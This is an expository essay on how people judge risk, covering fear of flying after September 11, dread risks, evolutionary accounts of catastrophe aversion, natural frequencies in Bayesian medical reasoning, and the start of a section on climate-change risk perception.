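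The network weights an expert who is right with probability v by (v − 0.5)^P, so an expert who is right half the time gets no weight. When P is 1.9, an expert who is right 80% of the time gets about twice the weight of one who is right 70% of the time, and about thirty times the weight of one who is right 55% of the time. The network therefore takes probabilities into account without anyone doing arithmetic.

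| | Told to be intuitive | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Choices matching the statistically best answer | 87% | 91% |
| People whom the network fitted best | 63% | 54% |
| People whom the calculation in steps fitted best | 24% | 33% |

Deliberation improved the choices by four percentage points, from an already high level. The network was the best model for most people in both groups, and for 59% overall. Forst and Glöckner assigned people to models using response times and confidence as well as choices, which helps because the models often lead to the same choice. People were slower and less confident when neither stock was clearly better. Someone who calculates in steps should take about equally long over every problem, since each contained eight predictions, but a network should take longer to settle when the options are close.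 That would also explain why choices between gambles of similar value feel demanding.

These results are good evidence against the idea that people told to deliberate switch to a different method, such as explicit arithmetic, but weaker evidence that only one process exists. The share of people whom the calculation fitted best rose from 24% to 33%, as a two-process theorist would predict. The difference between the groups was not significant, but the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of medium size or larger. Forst and Glöckner note that models they didn't test might fit equally well, and that other tasks or ways of encouraging deliberation might involve different processes.

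The two groups may also have been too similar. Nobody had a deadline or a pattern to memorise, and 5.6 seconds is long enough for some deliberation. The task also didn't set a strong wrong intuition against a right one. All the information was on the screen, the experts appeared in order of accuracy, and no stock was frightening. People might well use one process to combine four forecasts and still need another to stop themselves acting on a fear.

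## Driving instead of flying after September 11

After hijackers crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, millions of Americans had to decide whether to fly. Experiments with small sums of money can't show what people do when they think a choice like this might kill them. Many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 people died on the roads as a result, roughly six times the number he counted aboard the four planes.

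Gigerenzer blamed the fear of dread risks, which are improbable events that would kill many people at once. People tend to avoid such risks much more than hazards that kill as many people gradually. Preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, but few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this.

### Counting the extra deaths

Gigerenzer's first estimate, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered only October to December 2001. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, 353 more people died in car crashes in those months than on average in the same months from 1996 to 2000.

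Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the count to a full year. The number of fatal crashes had been very stable, ranging from about 2,500 each February to 3,500 each August. From January to August 2001 it averaged only nine a month above the 1996–2000 baseline. He added those nine to the baseline and counted the crashes above it:

317 (October to December 2001) + 1,188 (January to September 2002) = 1,505 crashes

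1,505 × 1.06 deaths per fatal crash = 1,595 deaths

Crashes exceeded the baseline in all twelve months and then returned to it.

The estimate of extra road deaths depends heavily on the baseline. *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (University of Michigan, 2004) describes an analysis by Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, who projected deaths from the trend in 2000 and early 2001. They found 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first figure.

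### The risk of a flight and of a drive

In *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), Sivak and Flannagan compared the risks of dying by plane and by car. Between 1992 and 2001, 433 passengers died on domestic flights of ten major American airlines, including 232 on the hijacked planes. The airlines made 54 million such flights with an average of 102 passengers, so the risk of dying was about 79 in a billion per nonstop flight. This risk hardly depends on distance, because about 95% of airline deaths worldwide happened around take-off or landing.

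The risk of driving rises with distance. On rural interstates, the safest roads, 1,511 drivers died in 2000 over 345 billion kilometres, or about 4.4 per billion kilometres. At that rate, driving 18 kilometres is as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight. Driving the length of an average flight, 1,157 kilometres, carries a risk of death of about 5 in a million, 65 times the risk of flying. Careful, sober drivers face less than the average risk, but even at a tenth of the average, the drive would be more than six times as dangerous as the flight.

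These figures include September 11. Flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if hijackings on that scale had happened about once a month for ten years.

### Did frightened flyers cause the deaths?

Passenger miles on US airlines were 20%, 17% and 12% lower in October, November and December 2001 than a year earlier. Nobody recorded how many of the people who avoided flying drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked at road traffic. The table shows how much it grew from the same months a year earlier.

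| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

Driving increased most on rural interstates, where people replacing a flight would mostly drive. Gigerenzer concluded that the extra driving ended after a year, when the extra deaths also ended.

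But the last row compares traffic with the previous winter, when it was already unusually heavy. Traffic grew another 0.5% from there, which left it about 3.5% above its level two years earlier. Two years of growth at the rate before the attacks would have added only 1.8%. Much of the extra driving therefore seems to have continued after the extra deaths stopped, which weakens the link between them.

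Researchers disagree about whether the attacks led to extra driving. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes an analysis by Su and colleagues, who noted that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970. Growth of 2.8% or 2.9% in late 2001 was therefore ordinary, and the slower growth earlier that year was unusual. Su and colleagues found no significant national increase in either miles driven or road deaths. However, they compared only three months in each of three years, which is too little data to detect a modest increase reliably.

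In 2012 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with data from all fifty states and Washington, D.C. Ayton and colleagues report that monthly driving per inhabitant grew by 27.2 miles in late 2001, against an average of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving grew somewhat more in states close to New York, where surveys had found the most stress. The opportunity to drive was a stronger predictor, with larger increases in states that had more highway or more cars per inhabitant. Traffic deaths rose most where driving had increased most, and had no clear relation to distance from New York.

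This is decent evidence that extra driving caused some of the deaths, but it can't show that the extra drivers were frightened flyers. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a published comment on Gigerenzer's first paper, warned against drawing conclusions about individuals from national totals. Flights fell and road deaths rose, but the people who died may not have been the ones who would otherwise have flown. Jonathan Baron found that fatal accidents rose more among drivers from out of state, who are more likely to have been driving instead of flying, which partly answers this objection.

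A simple switch from planes to cars also seems too small to explain the numbers. The ten airlines in the American Scientist article carried an average of about 138 million passengers a quarter, counting each leg of a journey separately, and passenger numbers fell by 18% in late 2001, according to the article. If all 25 million missing passengers had instead driven the length of an average flight, alone, on a rural interstate, about 126 more drivers would have died, which is well below 353 and far below 1,018. The figure is rough because it leaves out smaller airlines and more dangerous roads, but the calculation is also generous in assuming that nobody stayed at home.

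The University of Michigan reports that after the September 11 attacks, miles driven on rural interstates rose about 4% more than expected, but deaths there rose only 1% more. Local roads accounted for 45% of the extra deaths, and pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the victims. Sivak and Flannagan suggested that many people had replaced their flights with family trips nearer home.

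Another possibility is that people drove worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* summarises the case made by Su and colleagues, who found that the rate of road deaths rose only in the Northeast, the region closest to the World Trade Center. Fatal crashes involving drugs or alcohol also increased sharply there. If stress explains the deaths, fear still caused them, but not by making people drive instead of fly, so telling people that flying is safer would have saved few lives. But stress near New York doesn't explain the increases in more distant states. Both causes were probably at work, and it is unclear from the data how much each contributed.

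Some people may have avoided airports because of the queues. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that new security delays and costs led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year by persuading passengers on short routes to drive. He also points to work by Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon. If the extra driving did continue into 2003, queues and costs explain it better than a fear that faded. Cuts to flights would have had a similar effect, since travellers without a convenient flight may drive even if they aren't afraid of flying.

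### Madrid and London

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. In *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, López-Rousseau found that Spaniards then avoided trains, as Americans had avoided planes after September 11, but only for about two months. Road traffic fell too, and so did road deaths. López-Rousseau suggested that Spaniards didn't switch to driving because they depended less on cars than Americans did, and because decades of terrorism had made them less easily alarmed.

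On July 7, 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in London. Ayton and colleagues used data from earlier years to predict how much Londoners would have travelled without the attacks. In the nine months after the attacks, Londoners made 7.1% fewer underground journeys and 10.6% more bicycle journeys than predicted. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were injured or killed than predicted, an increase of about 15%. Car casualties did not rise. Driving into central London was expensive and parking was scarce, so cycling was the more practical alternative.

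Cycling was much more dangerous than taking the underground, with about 153 deaths per billion trips in 2004 compared with 9 on the underground, most of them suicides or trespassers. The London case also helps separate fear of attack from the inconvenience of airport queues, because underground passengers faced no new security checks. The evidence is still only a correlation, and nobody observed individuals switching from train to bicycle.

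### Why losing many people at once might matter more

Gigerenzer suggested that natural selection may have prepared people to learn to avoid dread risks after a single experience. Our ancestors lived in small hunter-gatherer bands, and a disaster that killed many members at once could have left too few people for the band to survive. He also considered that people may not know the statistics and that drivers feel in control, but he thought no single explanation was enough. Front-seat passengers, for example, have little control over a car but are seldom afraid.

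In the Los Angeles Times (2004), the psychologist David Myers proposed that people inherited a different fear, that of heights and confinement. This could contribute to a fear of flying, but a fear of heights would not explain why Spaniards avoided trains.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, tested the idea about small groups. They reasoned that if people especially fear losing their whole social circle, fear should stop growing once a disaster is large enough to kill everyone they know. People rarely keep in active contact with more than 100 to 200 others. The researchers asked people in Spain, Germany, the United States and elsewhere to rate from 0 to 10 how afraid they would be if a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake killed 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town.

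In the first experiment, with 83 Spanish students, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The same pattern appeared in larger groups. People who imagined losing money were more upset about losing 1,000 euros than 100, so the pattern was not simply due to insensitivity to large numbers.

In two other experiments, Americans said how many deaths would make them feel each of five levels of fear. The median answer for the highest level was 100. Participants in the second experiment also estimated how many people they were regularly in touch with or cared about, and the median was 77.

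The pattern is clear, but its evolutionary explanation is less so. If the explanation is right, people with larger social circles should need more deaths to reach the highest level of fear. The half with larger circles gave a median of 150 deaths, against 40 for the other half, but the correlation across individuals was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Circle size therefore seems to be at most one influence among several. The median answers for the five levels were 1, 5, 10 to 15, 25 to 50, and 100, so people may simply have chosen convenient round numbers. A disease that kills 1,000 people in a town is also ten times as likely to kill any given resident as one that kills 100. If people were no more afraid of the deadlier disease, they were neglecting a tenfold increase in their own risk, much as people offered nearly the same price to avoid a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance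 of a shock.

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argued that sudden losses harm a population more than equal losses spread over time, even when the group survives. Their simplest example has 40 people, ten in each of four age groups. At each step, everyone moves up one age group, the oldest die, and each young adult has one child. If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population falls to 35, then to 30 because those five have no children, and stays there. If a disease instead kills one young adult at each of five steps, the population also falls to 30, but more slowly. The number of people alive, added up over every step, is 20 "people-years" lower with the disaster than with the disease.

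Simulations of groups of 160 people and of the whole United States population mostly gave the same result, especially when the victims were children or young adults. Bodemer and colleagues concluded that greater fear of dread risks is not an irrational bias.

In the 40-person example, the totals differ only because the disaster's victims die earlier. The disease kills its five victims an average of two steps later, and each death removes two people from every later step (the victim's place and a child's), so the difference is 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. If the disease had killed two people before the disaster, one at the same time and two after it, the totals would have been equal. The example gives a reason to postpone deaths, but it doesn't give a reason to fear deaths that happen together.

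### Hazards that relatives share

McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025) made a better case using genetics in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*. They pointed out that natural selection acts on genes, so what matters is how fast the relatives who carry a gene multiply. A hazard that strikes many of them together reduces that rate more than one that strikes them separately.

Two hypothetical families each start with 1,000 people and add 6% a year through births. In the first, accidents kill 5% of the family every year, striking each person independently. In the second, no one dies in most years, but about once a decade a flood kills half the family. The average death rate is 5% a year in both.

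| | Independent accidents | Shared floods |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5% every year | 50% once in ten years |
| Change over ten years | 1.06¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ = 1.07 | 1.06¹⁰ × 0.5 = 0.90 |
| Family size after a century, starting from 1,000 | about 2,010 | about 330 |

The family facing accidents doubles, while the family facing floods shrinks by two-thirds, because growth compounds. A family that has lost half its members has to double to recover, with only half as many parents. If many families faced random floods, a typical one would dwindle. Their average size would still match that of the families facing accidents, but only because a few escaped most of the floods and became enormous.

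McNamara and colleagues expressed a gene's long-run growth rate as

r = R − (M_D + αM_C), where α = −log(1 − p)/p

R is the birth rate, M_D the death rate from independent hazards, and M_C the death rate from shared catastrophes. p is the proportion of the gene's carriers who die in each catastrophe, and the logarithm is natural. α is how many times worse a shared death is for the gene than an independent one. If each catastrophe kills 1% of the carriers, α is 1.005 and the difference hardly matters. It rises to 1.39 at 50%, about 1.5 at 60%, and about 2.6 at 90%. Selection could therefore favour people who accept a somewhat higher risk of dying alone to avoid a smaller risk of dying with their relatives.

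The researchers then applied the model to cars and planes. Each relative regularly has to make a journey. A car kills its driver with probability μ, independently of the others, whereas a plane crashes with probability λ and kills every relative who flew that day. If flying is safer, the gene does best when each relative flies with probability

p* = 1 − λ/μ

In McNamara and colleagues' model, if flying is half as dangerous as driving, family members should fly half the time and drive half the time, so that one crash cannot kill them all. In the American figures, flying is 65 times safer, so the share of journeys they should fly, p*, is 1 − 1/65, or 98.5%. Even if a traveller's whole family took the same plane, the model would justify driving on only about one journey in 65. Strangers fill most planes, and McNamara and colleagues accept that avoiding flights today makes no evolutionary sense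 unless a substantial share of one's close relatives are on board. They therefore explain the avoidance of flying as a mismatch, in which a bias that once protected families persists among people who travel with strangers.

The theory also requires that past disasters killed a large share of a gene's carriers. If early humans often moved between groups, a disaster in one group would have killed only a small share. McNamara and colleagues reply that droughts or storms could have hit neighbouring groups together. They did not test whether people have the bias. When researchers ask people to compare death tolls directly, most don't show it. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, list 19 results from studies of decisions about other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred to risk a catastrophe rather than accept the same expected number of deaths with less chance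 of a very large toll. People clearly preferred to avoid the catastrophe in only three.

Families may also have good reasons to share a risk. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family divides, but if they all fly together, nobody is left to grieve. People who love each other might therefore sensibly choose the same plane, even though selection on genes would favour splitting up.

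### Did calculation fail?

Calculation failed only if travellers had the right figures, or could have got them, and drove anyway. Sivak and Flannagan wrote that most nervous flyers "know full well that flying is safer than driving". Gigerenzer wrote that few people realise how short a drive is as dangerous as a flight. Both may be right, because someone can know that flying is safer without knowing that the difference is 65-fold. But none of these studies of traffic and deaths included a survey of what travellers knew, how afraid they were or why they drove. Some may have lacked the figure, some may have thought the attacks had made it out of date, and others may have believed it but been too frightened to fly.

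Gigerenzer recommended telling the public that driving a dozen miles is as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight. He thought this would help people understand and control their reactions, though it would not change everyone's behaviour. McNamara disagrees, saying in the University of Exeter's *Scientists find evolutionary explanation for “irrational” Dread Risk behaviour* that people probably have an evolved bias however well informed they are. But his model doesn't include people learning statistics, so it can't show whether statistics help. An experiment could test this by giving the figures to some nervous travellers but not others and recording how they travel.

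Denovan, Dagnall and colleagues (2017) provide the nearest evidence in *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change*. They gave British adults 20 problems about probability and asked how much terrorism had changed their habits, such as flying or visiting cities. Among the 255 people they analysed, those who solved more problems reported slightly less change (a correlation of −0.24) and tended to see less risk in a range of activities (−0.31).

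The result fits the idea that understanding probability keeps fear from changing behaviour, but a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people. Most participants reported little change, and nobody checked their actual behaviour. Denovan and colleagues also found that people with a more "intuitive" thinking style reported more change, but they measured that style with a questionnaire about losing touch with reality. It included the statement "I feel that my wishes or thoughts will come true as if by magic". Someone can rely on gut feeling about planes without believing in magic, so this finding is weak evidence about ordinary intuition.

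Experience may change behaviour more than statistics do. During the wave of attacks in Israel between 2000 and 2003, foreign tourists' hotel visits fell sharply, but Israelis' visits hardly fell. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that each uneventful evening out made residents less afraid. Ayton and colleagues note that the difference may instead have arisen because tourists could easily holiday elsewhere, while Israelis lived with the danger wherever they went.

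Avoiding a dread risk isn't always a mistake. Statistics describe the past, and a shocking event may signal that the future will differ. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. September 11 could have been the first of many attacks, and 14 weeks later a man tried to blow up another American airliner. But driving would have been safer than flying only if a disaster of that size happened about every month, and one day of attacks was weak evidence that this would happen.

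Fear is also unpleasant in itself, and the extra danger of one drive is small. Ayton and colleagues report that American regulators typically consider it worth spending 1 to 10 million dollars to save a life. At those values, avoiding an extra 5-in-a-million risk of death is worth 5 to 50 dollars. Someone who knew these figures could still reasonably choose to drive if they would pay 100 dollars to avoid a terrifying flight and didn't mind the hours at the wheel. But if 25 million people made that choice, more than a hundred of them would die as a result.

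## Working out the risk from a medical test in percentages or in counts

A patient whose screening test comes back positive often has to work out the risk of disease from several other figures. Most people get it badly wrong when those figures are percentages, but more get it right when the same figures are given as counts of people, so explicit reasoning can correct an estimate of danger here.

### One problem in two formats

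Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease. A test detects 90 per cent of cases, but 9 per cent of healthy people also test positive. A person with no symptoms takes the test, and it is positive. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that they are ill. It divides the probability of being ill and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

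p(ill, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So 9 of the 98 positive tests come from people who are ill, which is again about 9 per cent.

With percentages, the solver has to subtract, multiply twice, add and divide. Someone who already has the counts of positive tests, 9 from ill people and 89 from healthy people, only needs to add these whole numbers and divide 9 by the total. They also don't have to remember that the disease is rare, because the counts already reflect its rarity.

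Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They must all come from one group, with its actual mix of ill and healthy people. It is also true that 90 of every 100 ill people and 9 of every 100 healthy people test positive, but these counts come from two groups of equal size. Anyone who compared 90 with 9 would conclude that about 91 per cent of people who test positive are ill.

### How many people get it right

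*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes an earlier study by Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians estimated the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 70 to 80 per cent. The correct answer was 7.8 per cent. The test detected 80 per cent of cancers, so many of the physicians had probably confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) attributes such errors mainly to how people represent the problem and less to their arithmetic.

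Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this type. They counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the student's written working followed Bayes' rule. Students solved 16% of the problems when the figures were percentages and 46% when they were counts.

The researchers also wrote shorter versions with most of the arithmetic already done. In the percentage version, 10.3% of women tested positive, and 0.8% both had cancer and tested positive. The share of correct answers rose to 28% with the short percentage versions. In the count version, 103 of every 1,000 women tested positive, and 8 of every 1,000 both had cancer and tested positive. Students had to fill in how many of the women who tested positive had cancer, as "__ out of __". They could copy 8 and 103 straight from the problem, but half the answers to the short count problems were still wrong.

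A study at Harvard Medical School asked staff and students how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if one person in 1,000 has it and the test has a "false positive rate" of 5%. The answer is about 2% if the test catches every case, but only 18% of them solved the problem. Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, used the same problem and got much higher success rates from paid volunteers at Stanford University.

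| Version of the problem | Students | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 | 12% |
| Percentages, with the terms explained | 25 | 36% |
| Counts, with percentages in brackets | 50 | 60% |
| Counts only | 50 | 76% |
| Counts, with students marking ill people and positive tests on a grid of 100 squares | 25 | 92% |

Explaining the terms tripled the success rate, so some of the original failures were misreadings. The commonest wrong answer was 95%, which is what someone would say if they thought a 5% false positive rate meant that 5% of people with positive tests were healthy. (The 92% is slightly generous, because it includes two students who forgot to count the ill person among the positive tests.)

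Nine students solved the explained version with percentages, and seven of them showed their working. All seven had imagined a fixed number of people and counted how many would fall into each category. The only student whose notes included an attempt at Bayes' formula got the wrong answer, 99.905%. So most of the students who succeeded with percentages did so by deliberately converting them to counts.

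Counts help doctors too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians got 46% of their answers right when given counts and 10% when given percentages, and that counts helped in all four diagnostic tasks.

### Did minds evolve to handle counts?

Cosmides and Tooby argued that a hunter can observe that 5 of the last 20 hunts in the north canyon succeeded, but nobody can observe a 25 per cent chance that today's hunt will succeed. Their evolved-frequency hypothesis is that natural selection could therefore have produced mechanisms for reasoning about such counts, but not about the probability of a single event.

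Counts also keep information that a percentage loses. From "5 of 20", the hunter can see how many hunts the estimate is based on, and after another failure can update it to "5 of 21". If the seasons change, the hunter can recount using only the winter hunts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a new disease. Eight of the 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. To judge the next patient with the symptom, the doctor needs to remember only the 8 and the 95.

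Some evidence supports part of this. Cosmides and Tooby cite experiments in which people kept an accurate record, without trying, of how often things happened, and children of about seven did as well as adults. But people don't always use such records when they make judgements. Barbey and Sloman's *Base-rate respect* (2007) describes an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients, learning after each one whether they had been right. One disease was three times as common as the other. When people later estimated how often patients with a given symptom had each disease, their answers reflected how informative the symptom seemed and not how common the diseases were.

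Griffin, Koehler and Brenner, replying to Barbey and Sloman, reported a similar result from a simulated stock market. Participants learned accurately how often share prices rose, but largely ignored this when judging a particular company. They had experienced the events one at a time, as an ancestral hunter would have, whereas the Stanford students had only read numbers in a paragraph. If people have an evolved ability to reason from experienced frequencies, it should have worked at least as well in the simulated market as on the written problem.

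### The nested-sets explanation

Barbey and Sloman proposed that counts help because they make it easy to see how groups fit inside one another. The 9 ill people are a subset of the 98 who test positive, who are a subset of the 1,000. People who see this can reach the answer with general-purpose deliberation, while those who don't fall back on an intuitive association between a positive test and the disease. On this account, percentages should also help if the wording or a diagram shows how the groups fit together, and counts should not help if this is hidden.

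Girotto and Gonzalez tested the first of these predictions by describing one person's "chances". The person had 4 chances in 100 of having an infection. Three of those 4 chances were associated with a positive test, as were 12 of the other 96. Some participants were asked for the chance of infection after a positive test in one step. Others were first asked how many of the 100 chances were associated with a positive test (15), and then how many of those were associated with the infection (3). Laura Macchi varied whether the figures showed one group as part of another.

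| Experiment | Single-case probabilities, groups hard to see | Single-case probabilities, groups easy to see | Counts, groups hard to see | Counts, groups easy to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girotto and Gonzalez | 8% | 43% | 18% | 58% |
| Macchi | 6% | 33% | 3% | 40% |

In both experiments, making the groups visible raised the share of correct answers far more than changing from probabilities to counts did. Sloman and colleagues found a similar effect, with 20% correct answers on an ordinary percentage problem and 48% when either the wording or a diagram of nested circles made the groups clear.

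The advantage of counts also varied. In one experiment by Sloman and colleagues, 51% of participants answered correctly with counts, but in another only 31% did, which was not reliably more than with percentages. Evans and colleagues found that 35% answered correctly with counts and 24% with percentages, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that none of this contradicted them. They had claimed that natural frequencies help, not that all counts do, and they had predicted in 1995 that percentages would work better when the wording removed some of the arithmetic. They regard "3 of 15 chances" as a natural frequency because it uses the same whole numbers and needs the same calculation. They also consider "nested sets" a new name for their own formula.

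They are largely right about the overlap, but in defending their work they also wrote that their predictions came only from analysing the calculations, and that nobody could derive them from the evolutionary argument. If so, the success of counts is no evidence that minds evolved to use them, because a format that removes two multiplications would help any mind, whatever its evolutionary history.

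The explanations differ more clearly over what people do when they succeed. An automatic, evolved mechanism should work about equally well in everyone, whereas deliberation should depend on ability and effort. Barbey and Sloman cite work by Brase and colleagues showing that success with counts was more common at selective universities and when participants were paid. That would also help to explain the Stanford results. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, likewise found that individual differences in cognitive processing predicted performance. Both findings favour deliberation, though a weaker version of the evolutionary view could allow that people need effort to apply the evolved mechanism to a written problem.

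Another experiment by Girotto and Gonzalez suggests that people can reason about a single event by considering the possibilities in front of them, without having counted similar events. They showed children a bag with four round chips, all black, and four square chips, three white and one black. Children of about five bet that the experimenter would draw a black chip, but switched to white when told that the chip in the experimenter's hand was square.

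Even if Barbey and Sloman are right about nested sets, it doesn't follow that people have two systems of reasoning. Keren, van Rooij and Schul objected that almost any theory of the mind allows that some problems are easier when laid out well. Barbey and Sloman agreed that the two ideas are logically separate, but still thought two systems gave the simplest explanation.

### Most people still fail

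McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of these experiments. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the pooled results of the version published in 2017, 24% of people solved the problems with counts, compared with 4% with percentages. Even with counts, then, about three-quarters of people failed. In their subtitle, Weber and colleagues attribute this to "frequency phobia", which suggests that some people avoid working with counts even when they have them.

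Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 342 college students medical risk problems and found that using counts instead of percentages helped mainly those who were good with numbers. This fits the view that counts make deliberation easier but don't replace it. It also suggests that a better leaflet may not be enough for patients who struggle with numbers.

Training can raise success well above these levels. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule and others to turn the probabilities into counts using grids or tree diagrams. Almost nobody could solve the problems before the training.

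| Training | Correct just after training | Correct five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Using Bayes' rule | about 60% | about 20% |
| Turning probabilities into counts | 75–90% | still high |

When the researchers offered money for remembering the rule, people trained to use it still got about 70% right after the delay. Some had practised to earn the money. So people can remember the rule if they have a reason to, but they seem to remember how to draw the groups even without a reason.

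Brief lessons may owe much of their effect to practice. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 members of the public screening problems that used counts. Some read a short text that highlighted the important wording, some watched an animation, and the rest worked through more problems. The researchers tested everyone again 8 to 10 days later and found that practice alone helped about as much as the lessons.

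Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) point out in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* that counts may also be less suitable when a patient has several tests. They tested an alternative that uses odds. In the screening example, the odds of illness before testing are 1 to 99. An ill person is ten times as likely to test positive as a healthy one (90% against 9%), so a positive result multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10 to 99. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, another positive result gives 100 to 99, or about a 50% chance of illness. With counts, the patient would have to divide the 9 ill and 89 healthy people who tested positive again, by their second result.

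### From a better estimate to a different decision

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, like Cosmides and Tooby, asked participants only for estimates. Their results can't show whether a patient who feared the risk was 90 per cent would worry less or choose a different treatment after learning it was 9 per cent.

Barbey and Sloman describe an experiment by Brase that comes a little closer to measuring decisions. People read that a virus would infect a certain number of Americans, given either as a count, such as "one of every 100 Americans", or as a percentage. They rated how serious the threat was and said how much of every 100 dollars in the health budget they would spend on it. Small risks seemed more serious when given as counts, but people allocated about the same amount either way. The budget was imaginary, and nobody had to correct a mistaken estimate before allocating it.

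Counts can also change people's choices without improving their estimates. Another reply to Barbey and Sloman reports that people were far more willing to recommend releasing prisoners when told they had a 10% chance of reoffending than when told that 10 out of 100 would reoffend. The reply suggests that the count makes it easier to picture real people committing crimes. As with the jelly beans, people may respond to the ten and overlook the hundred. A doctor who tells a patient that 9 of 98 people with this result are ill might therefore correct the patient's estimate and still frighten them.

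Whether the corrected estimate should change a decision depends on the harm of each possible error, as it did for the antelope. Suppose that missing the disease is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up test. The follow-up is worthwhile if the chance of illness is above about 1 per cent, so the patient should have it whether they believe the risk is 9 per cent or 90 per cent. If missing the disease is only five times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the threshold for operating is 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. When one patient in six is ill, operating on all six means five unnecessary operations, which together do as much harm as missing the one who is ill. A patient who believed the risk was 90 per cent would therefore agree to an operation that they would put off if they understood it was 9 per cent. To find out whether better estimates lead to better medical decisions,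 researchers would need to study choices like this one, where the estimate changes the decision.

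## Climate change, a grave risk that raises little alarm

A patient who thinks a positive test means a 90 per cent chance of illness is more frightened than the figures justify. Climate change is the opposite case, since the figures indicate serious danger but many people feel fairly calm. If deliberation can correct intuition, it should be able to increase alarm as well as reduce it.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tried to explain why the public worried less about global warming than climate scientists did. Weber argued that fear moves people to protect themselves much more than knowledge of a danger does. Fear comes mainly from personal experience and only weakly from experts' statistics. It also depends on features of the danger, such as a lack of control and the prospect of catastrophe, which Weber thought people had probably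 evolved to fear. Most people hear of climate change as a slow shift in averages, with its worst effects decades away, and they may think they could always move, for example from Miami to Vancouver.

On this account, someone who accepts the climate forecasts but isn't worried has a sound estimate of the risk but too little fear, whereas the frightened flyer has too much. Weber also cites evidence that wording alone can change how people feel about a risk. Reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use a scientific name for it.

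### Learning the odds from experience

People who read that they have a 1 per cent chance of an electric shock will pay a lot to avoid it. But many homeowners on flood plains don't buy flood insurance even when the government subsidises it. This may be because people treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience than when they read about it.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this with 100 students in Israel. Half read the odds of two options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click produced a sample outcome. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real, at two cents a point.

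| Safer option | Riskier option | Took the risk after reading the odds | Took the risk after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for certain | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| 25% chance of winning 3 | 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

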